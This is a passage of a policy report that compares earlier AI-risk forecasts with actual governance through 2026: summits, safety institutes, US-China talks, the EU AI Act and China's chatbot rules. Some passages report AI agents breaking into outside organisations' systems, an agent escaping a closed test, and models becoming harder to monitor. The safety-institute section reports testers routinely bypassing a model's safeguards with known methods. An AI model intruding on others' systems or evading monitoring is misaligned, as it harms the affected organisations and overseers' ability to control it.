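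Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used a different precedent in an essay that *Elites and AI* also quotes. The United States had unilaterally and unconditionally given up developing biological weapons, because they were hard to create but easy to copy, and terrorists or hostile states might get hold of them. Joy's example requires no treaty, because a state that thinks a weapon endangers its owner has different payoffs from the ones Miller assumed.

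Almost no earlier scenario described governments' first response, which was to hold a summit every six to twelve months and issue a non-binding statement at each one.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify the risks they shared, to build a scientific understanding of them, and to meet again.

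On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with the leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute that week. Britain also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks from Yoshua Bengio, with a panel nominated by about thirty countries. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The Bletchley promises that were easiest to check were kept, though none of them required anyone to build AI more slowly.

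Ian Hogarth, who had forecast an arms race five years earlier, was by then chairing the British task force that became the safety institute. The institute was one of the few institutions meant to help avoid such a race.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which gave innovation and inclusiveness the same prominence as safety. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign the statement that 27 countries and the EU issued there. The ministers hoped to have proposals by the next summit for the level at which a model's risks become severe, but they had no agreed thresholds to announce when the summit took place.

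The companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each company agreed to set its own threshold at which a severe risk from its models would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and publish both by the next summit. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. This promise was the closest any summit came to Miller's choice between fast and slow.

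By the spring of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a safety framework, though the one from xAI, Elon Musk's company, was only a draft. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen, had not published a framework.

A dispute over Google showed how little force the Seoul commitments had. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a full safety report, and later confirmed that it had given the British institute access only after the release. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, which Google denied. The commitments referred to testing by outside parties "as appropriate", wording that both sides could cite, and no institution existed to decide who was right.

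### Paris and New Delhi

The titles of the next two meetings no longer mentioned safety. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Bengio had published his full report less than two weeks earlier, but it had little effect on the agenda.

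The Paris statement called for AI that is safe, ethical, open and inclusive. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 61 signatories, including China, India, France and Germany. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance instead objected to a cautious approach in general, telling the summit that he had come to discuss opportunity rather than safety and warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

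The new US administration refused to sign the Paris statement, although it would not have slowed any American laboratory, because signing would have endorsed an approach the administration had campaigned against. The refusal counts against the view that governments will sign any statement that places no burden on them.

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first of the series in the Global South. According to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), 86 countries and two international organizations had endorsed the final declaration by 21 February. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government reference page, gives a total of 91, probably because a few more joined later. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and the EU all endorsed the declaration. The United States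 and China had last signed the same summit text at Bletchley, since China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris.

The participants could agree on the New Delhi declaration because it committed them to so little. In the preamble, reproduced in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), they invoked the principle of welfare for all and said that humanity must share AI's benefits. One of the declaration's seven pillars concerns secure and trusted systems, and others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and worker training. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the contents as voluntary principles.

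Most of the concrete promises in New Delhi were about money. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the summit's boost at $200 billion. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in commitments for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Such totals usually combine new plans with old ones and cover many years, so they are a poor guide to what companies will spend.

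The summits had already moved beyond frontier risks by the Paris meeting, although The Week credits India, a later host, with widening the subject to development. Its description of the first three summits as concerned with frontier risks fits Bletchley and partly fits Seoul. The change had several causes. Each host chose a theme that suited its own economy, poorer countries had more to gain from access to AI than from rules for companies they did not have, and the American government that helped to start the series had lost an election. New Delhi had about three times as many signatories as Bletchley, and its text was less concerned with the danger that had prompted the first meeting.

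### How a safety institute works

The safety institutes kept operating after the summits stopped focusing on safety. A developer gives an institute access to a model, ideally some weeks before release and sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could carry out long tasks without supervision. They also try to defeat the safeguards, and they report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

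| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Created by ministers, with no statute of its own | Created by the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own |
| Money | £100 million to start its predecessor, the task force; about £66 million a year by 2025 | Up to $10 million in its first appropriation, in 2024 |
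| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A much smaller team, with help from other agencies |
| Access to models | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Voluntary written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Neither institute can demand access to a model or block its release. If a developer refuses access, officials can only complain, in private or in public. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the British institute test their models before release. Britain's Labour Party promised that year to pass a law covering the developers of the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

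Access improved in the second half of 2024, when the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. The testers found they could routinely get round Claude's built-in safeguards using publicly known methods. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their results in November. A regulator might have made the company fix the weakness before release, but the institutes could only report it. A published report from a government laboratory is still of some use to customers and rival researchers.

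Developers have their own reasons to let governments test their models. Governments employ weapons specialists and hold secret information that a company cannot get elsewhere, and a company that has allowed testing can point to it if something goes wrong. Cooperation depends on these reasons outweighing the disadvantage of a delay in a competitive market. Testers are also careful about offending the companies, since a developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model from testing.

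Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes within months of the Paris summit. Britain announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the announcement suggested, because the institute had always worked mostly on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it kept its staff and its access to AI models.

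The United States went further when it renamed its institute in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told the renamed center to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, resist foreign rules that burdened American companies, and test American models by voluntary agreement. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The center had been set up to measure danger, and it now also had a role in commercial competition. It had survived even though President Trump, on his first day in office, revoked the executive order that accompanied its creation.

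Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member, but a group of Chinese research bodies presented itself in Paris three months later as the country's counterpart to the institutes. The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model in different languages, or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They want to find out whether testers in different countries get the same results and, if not, why. In December 2025 the members renamed the network, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science".

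That title describes the network's position in 2026 quite well. The network compares and improves methods, and each government decides what to do with the results. It has no inspectors and no right to see a model. Among its members, only the EU's office has a law on frontier models to enforce. The network is far weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, but it has been much easier to create, and an inspectorate would need agreed tests before it could enforce anything.

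Unlike the intelligence agencies that Bostrom had described monitoring AI developers, the institutes advertise for staff, publish many of their results and test models with the developers' consent. They do have ties to intelligence agencies, however. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the original task force, and the US National Security Agency joined a group on AI and national security that the American institute set up in November 2024. Intelligence agencies may also be secretly watching developers, especially foreign ones, so the form of the visible institutions doesn't prove Bostrom's expectation wrong. He did not foresee, however, that companies would invite governments to test their models.

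### Washington and Beijing

None of these arrangements brings together testers from the United States and China, the two players in Miller's game. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not announce a second round. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Contacts resumed in 2026 as part of the trade negotiations. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with another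 round of talks in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The American government, however, described the November talks as the inaugural ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The two governments also disagreed about what to call the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, in a statement quoted by Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Chinese announcements kept "artificial intelligence". Trump's term resembles Bostrom's "superintelligence" but covers any AI, so its use in a diplomatic text doesn't mean that either government thinks the kind of system Bostrom described is near.

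The incident channel is meant to help keep an AI incident from being mistaken for an attack. Earlier in the year, autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems, including an Australian government health portal. If agents broke into a Chinese or American power grid, the country responsible would need to convince the other that it was not attacking. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought nobody yet knew how it would do so.

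An incident channel would need more than a telephone line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the reports, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. He also thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information. That may be the hardest condition to meet, because a useful report on an escaped agent would reveal some of what the agent can do. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations could bear.

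Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November. He said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics. If the exchange happens, it will bring the safety institutes' work into US-China relations, which the international network of institutes has not done.

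Six days after that speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved and that the presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

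The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but so far it is only Bessent's account of a conversation he took part in. No written statement from the meeting contains it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It also isn't clear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

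China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, again as part of the trade talks, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

### Does the record fit the dilemma?

Miller was right on the main point, since nothing the United States and China have announced would oblige either to build advanced AI more slowly. Washington has kept trying to limit China's supply of computing power, even in the week of a friendly summit, and Trump said in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, said before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported.

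But two countries can race without being in a prisoner's dilemma. In Miller's story, the rivals understand the danger and badly want an agreement, but their incentives prevent one. It isn't clear that today's governments see the danger or want an agreement in that way. Trump has called the technology almost completely good, and a leader who believes that doesn't prefer mutual restraint to a race. He would race even if he were certain that China would keep its word. On this reading, the obstacle is what governments believe about the danger, and better verification would do little until those beliefs change. Miller correctly predicted a race, but his explanation of why the rivals fail to agree can't be tested yet.

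Governments have also cooperated in ways that Miller's model cannot represent, because it gives each country only one decision. Real governments make many decisions, and in a repeated game cooperation can survive even among rivals who distrust each other. A government gives up little by telling a rival about an escaped agent, and both sides expect to need the favour returned. A country that slowed down, however, might get no second chance if the other side cheated, so that decision still has the features that worried Miller. Governments have so far cooperated on the first kind of problem and competed on the second, roughly as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. They opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

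The summits did not require any country to give up an advantage, so neither their success nor their shift towards investment is strong evidence about whether Miller was right. Those who hoped for a treaty can fairly say that the summits produced a scientific report, a set of testing bodies and a habit of meeting, all of which a treaty would need. But the trend since Bletchley weakens their case, because governments added members and subjects at each stage after Seoul and moved away from the question of what they would do if a model proved too dangerous to release.

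## Binding rules for general-purpose AI in the European Union and China

In the same years that the summits produced promises no court could enforce, the European Union and China wrote binding rules for AI companies, with penalties for breaking them. Both did this through ordinary law-making, without waiting for a disaster or declaring an emergency. Few of the earlier scenarios had given ordinary law-making such a large role.

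Aschenbrenner dismissed regulation most openly. In 2024 he called the plans then under discussion, including licences for frontier systems and safety standards, a "category error". He thought superintelligence would matter as much to national security as the atomic bomb had, so the state would end up running its development and rules for private products would be irrelevant. In *AI 2027* the White House and one company make the important decisions, officials consider emergency powers, and European leaders appear late in the story, holding summits to demand a pause. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Western governments are deadlocked. Bostrom accepted that governments might regulate civilian research, but only if political elites came to take the risk seriously.

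National governments gave the EU's AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, two weeks before Aschenbrenner published. He therefore knew that such laws could pass, and was predicting that they wouldn't matter. Only the older works can be judged on how well they predicted whether binding rules would exist.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit checks, and left most other uses alone. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which are hard to classify by use because the same model can write a job advertisement, rank the applicants and answer medical questions.

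The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, began discussing how the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks, suggested that supplying such a system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. Six months later France, as chair, proposed nearly the opposite: some of the high-risk duties would apply to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. The governments agreed on a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and too soon for it to have shaped the text. ChatGPT had much more influence on the European Parliament, which voted 499 to 28 in June 2023 to make developers of "foundation models" identify and reduce risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

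By the autumn, negotiators were close to agreeing on a scheme with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, which proposed regulating only the uses of AI and leaving the models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France now had a promising developer, the months-old Mistral, which the former digital minister Cédric O was advising. Germany had Aleph Alpha. Hogarth had predicted in 2018 that governments would protect national champions, and France dropped its own earlier proposal within eighteen months of gaining one.

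The talks ended late on 8 December 2023, after three days. The Act kept binding duties, but the heavier ones applied only to models above a threshold of training compute. By outside estimates, GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini Ultra had passed that threshold, and no European model had. Developers of open models got exemptions. The three governments had wanted a code of practice to replace the law, but it became one way of complying with it. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act entered into force that August.

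### What providers have to do

The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Guidelines summarized in the European Commission's *General FAQ* treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The compute figure is only a guide, so a narrow model above it may not count as general-purpose and a versatile model below it may.

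The law itself sets the higher threshold. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Systemic risk means a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, for example to public health or security. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

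| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
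| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model counts as open-source only if its provider releases the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, change and share the model. The provider also can't charge for it.

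Compute is a rough measure of danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model that led the field in 2023 is well behind three years later. Legislators chose it because a company can calculate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced so far, and the law obliges the Commission to adjust it when technology makes that necessary. The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

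Under these rules, a provider can release a model without a licence or any other permission, and regulators mostly check afterwards whether the provider has complied with the law.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code of Practice provides the details. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

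The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes down in advance how much risk it will accept from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It sends the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a report on each model before release, and in most cases it lets outside evaluators test the model. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments of a year earlier, but the AI Office can use the Code to judge whether a company is obeying the law.

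A week before the Code was published, the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend much of the Act for two years. Mistral still signed the Code, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the start of August 2025 the Code had about 26 signatories, none of them Chinese developers. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the one on copyright.

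Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice must still comply with the law, so Meta has to convince the Commission that it does so in some other adequate way. The AI Office promised signatories a year of leniency, until August 2026, during which it would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an American company plans to train a language model with 250 billion parameters (weights) on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter per token, so training would take about 6 × 250 billion × 20 trillion, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 300 times the guideline for a general-purpose model and three times the threshold for systemic risk.

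The company settles on this plan on 1 February 2027 and wants to release the model in Europe on 1 September. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The notice is therefore due by 15 February, possibly before training has begun.

In the notice, the company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it won't match the most advanced models. By 2027 that could well be true of a model this size. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, so arguing doesn't delay them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the company hears of the decision.

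By 1 September the company must have its documentation, an EU representative, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. It must also have tested the model, dealt with the risks it found and secured the weights. After release it must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Publishing the weights under an open licence would not remove any of these duties.

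A customer who adapts the finished model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original compute, here 10^25 FLOP. Almost no customer will use nearly that much, and one that did would have to document only its own changes.

If the company ignores these rules, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum would be €15 million for a company with a turnover of €200 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also demand access to the model, order the company to reduce a risk, and in an extreme case restrict the model or take it off the market, which a large developer would probably fear more than the fine.

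Had the company released the same model before 2 August 2025, it would have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would need to show compliance were not ready, and many member states had been slow to set up their supervisors. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its preamble that these two delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

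The high-risk duties would start on 2 August unless the amendment passed first. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected, Finland opposed adding new prohibited practices because arguing over them might use up the remaining time. Legislators added two anyway, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
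|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
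| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus is more than a postponement, though it is commonly described as one, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. It also added bans, and breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported on the day they took effect. The Omnibus also loosened the duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures that support such understanding. An independent explainer, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, therefore goes a little too far in stating that nothing already in force was rolled back.

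The rules for general-purpose models probably avoided delay for practical reasons. The Code of Practice already existed, so the rules didn't depend on the missing standards. The Commission also enforces them itself instead of relying on 27 national governments. And they affect few European companies, whereas the high-risk rules affect banks, hospitals, manufacturers and employers in every member state.

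### The first requests for information

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had adopted detailed procedures for using those powers, including how its staff would get access to a model they wanted to evaluate, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

The first requests for information went out that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

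One set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than thirty companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

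Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that such requests for information would become mandatory in August, and Mondaq calls them legally binding. But Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the AI Office headed them "Simple request for information". In the Act's separate procedure for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and can be fined only if it answers misleadingly. A provider of a general-purpose model, however, can be fined for failing to comply with a request for information as well as for a false answer. The heading suggests that the AI Office still chose to begin with a mild step.

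In October Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to incidents that summer in which the two companies' agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's list of subjects matches the August requests so closely that she may have been describing those rather than a new set. By late November, however, the Commission had asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes these questions and adds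 that officials also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, as the consolidated version in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An agent that escapes from a closed test fits neither category well. The Commission can argue that a provider of models with systemic risk must also address risks that arise during development. No court has yet ruled on the question, which matters because some of the most worrying behaviour of 2026 occurred before release.

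### China's rules for public AI services

China's measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and almost two years before the European duties began. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had published a draft in April and issued the final version with six other agencies in July.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and internal use. Providers must keep out content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, uphold "core socialist values", and respect intellectual property and personal data. When illegal content appears, they must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as nearly any public chatbot could,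 needs a security assessment and must file its algorithm with the regulator.

In practice, filing worked much like a licence. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the general public only at the end of August 2023, once the authorities had cleared them. A technical standard of February 2024 describes what clearance involves. A provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions, assessors put a sample of 1,000 or more to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit discourages companies from building a chatbot that avoids politics by refusing most questions. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

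China has since expanded the system gradually. The labelling rules took effect in September 2025, a national standard replaced the 2024 document that November, and an amendment extended the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI from January 2026. The government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but had not passed one by the end of 2025.

Chinese and European rules both cover general-purpose AI, but they address different risks. The EU imposes its heaviest duties on models trained with the most computing power, whoever uses them. China's strictest duties depend on who can use a service and what content it might give them. The 2023 Chinese measures would not cover a very powerful model that a Chinese company kept for its own researchers.

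China's rules also complicate the idea that countries racing to develop AI will not regulate it. Regulators were evidently worried about slowing their companies down, since they softened the draft. It had made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, while the final text requires only effective measures to improve both. But regulators still made every public chatbot wait for clearance, because control of information mattered more to the government than a few months' lead. In *AI 2027*, China steers AI by gathering its researchers into one state-led project, but the government's first binding step was to supervise many private products.

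### Which expectations came closest

No scenario described a law that attaches duties to general-purpose models above a threshold of training compute. Hogarth predicted the bargaining best. France and Germany behaved in November 2023 much as he had said states would, although they failed to get binding duties removed, and he had not predicted such duties. Kokotajlo's passage on partial, weakly enforced rules is about propaganda, though it also sounds like a fair description of the AI Act.

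Aschenbrenner claimed that such rules will stop mattering once superintelligence is near. This cannot be tested yet, because his dates have not passed. The AI Act slightly supports his view by exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the government project he expected could operate largely outside it. But "category error" was a poor description of what governments would do in the meantime. The EU began to enforce safety duties on frontier developers two years after he wrote, while those developers were still private companies.

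By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model, so someone who expected law to be absent or useless could argue that the EU's rules are little more than another summit declaration. In support of this view, more than thirty companies had published no training summary a year after the duty to do so began. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about its capacity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

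But the lack of a fine is weak evidence, because even a determined regulator would not have imposed one yet. The Commission had held the power to do so for only four months. Its investigation of Meta under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, began in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings only in December 2026, and Meta can still contest them before any decision (*Meta faces fines*, 2026). The Commission is also generally willing to fine American companies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) noted that it fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms.

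Companies had also reacted to the rules before anyone could fine them. Most leading American developers signed the Code, which requires reports to a regulator and sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Meta publicly refused, which it would have had little reason to do if it had thought the Code meaningless. In September 2026, days after the first requests, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). China's rules don't need fines to have an effect, since a company that fails the assessment can't open its service to the public.

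Binding law has come, contrary to the earlier prediction, but the prediction that it would not restrain anyone could still prove right. If OpenAI or Anthropic gives the European Commission an inadequate answer about its agents, the Commission can demand access to the company's models. What the Commission does in that case will be a better test than the first fine.

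## The American executive order of 2023 and its reversal

The United States also imposed duties on the developers of frontier models, through an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, by which time AI models had become much more capable. Several of the scenarios assume that the state becomes more involved in AI as AI becomes more capable, and the revocation fits that assumption poorly.

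### The assumption of steady escalation

The order of events in these scenarios implies that governments will not reduce their involvement as AI advances, though none states this as a rule. Bostrom's passage moves from monitoring to possible nationalization as projects advance. In *AI 2027*, Washington never reduces its role. The Pentagon starts buying from the fictional leading company in late 2026. After China steals a model early the next year, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and by the autumn officials sit on a committee that oversees the company.

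In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner listed reasons why America will need the government to run the development of superintelligence, then added "Yes, regardless of the Administration." The remark qualifies his claim about what America needs, though it sounds like a forecast that any president would act in the same way. His forecast begins in the next sentence, and he attached no political condition to it, although he published five months before a presidential election. He named other things that could change the timing, such as warning shots and how quickly a consensus forms.

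He expected a sudden shift, as with Covid, rather than steady growth. But he also extrapolated from 2023, and thought a couple more years like it would make drastic action politically acceptable. The government then withdrew a major safety measure in a year when the models kept improving, which counts against that extrapolation, although his deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed.

### How the order worked

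Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), fills 36 pages and covers subjects from biological weapons to job losses and discrimination. Its strictest provisions, which take up about one page, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing or planning a "dual-use foundation model".

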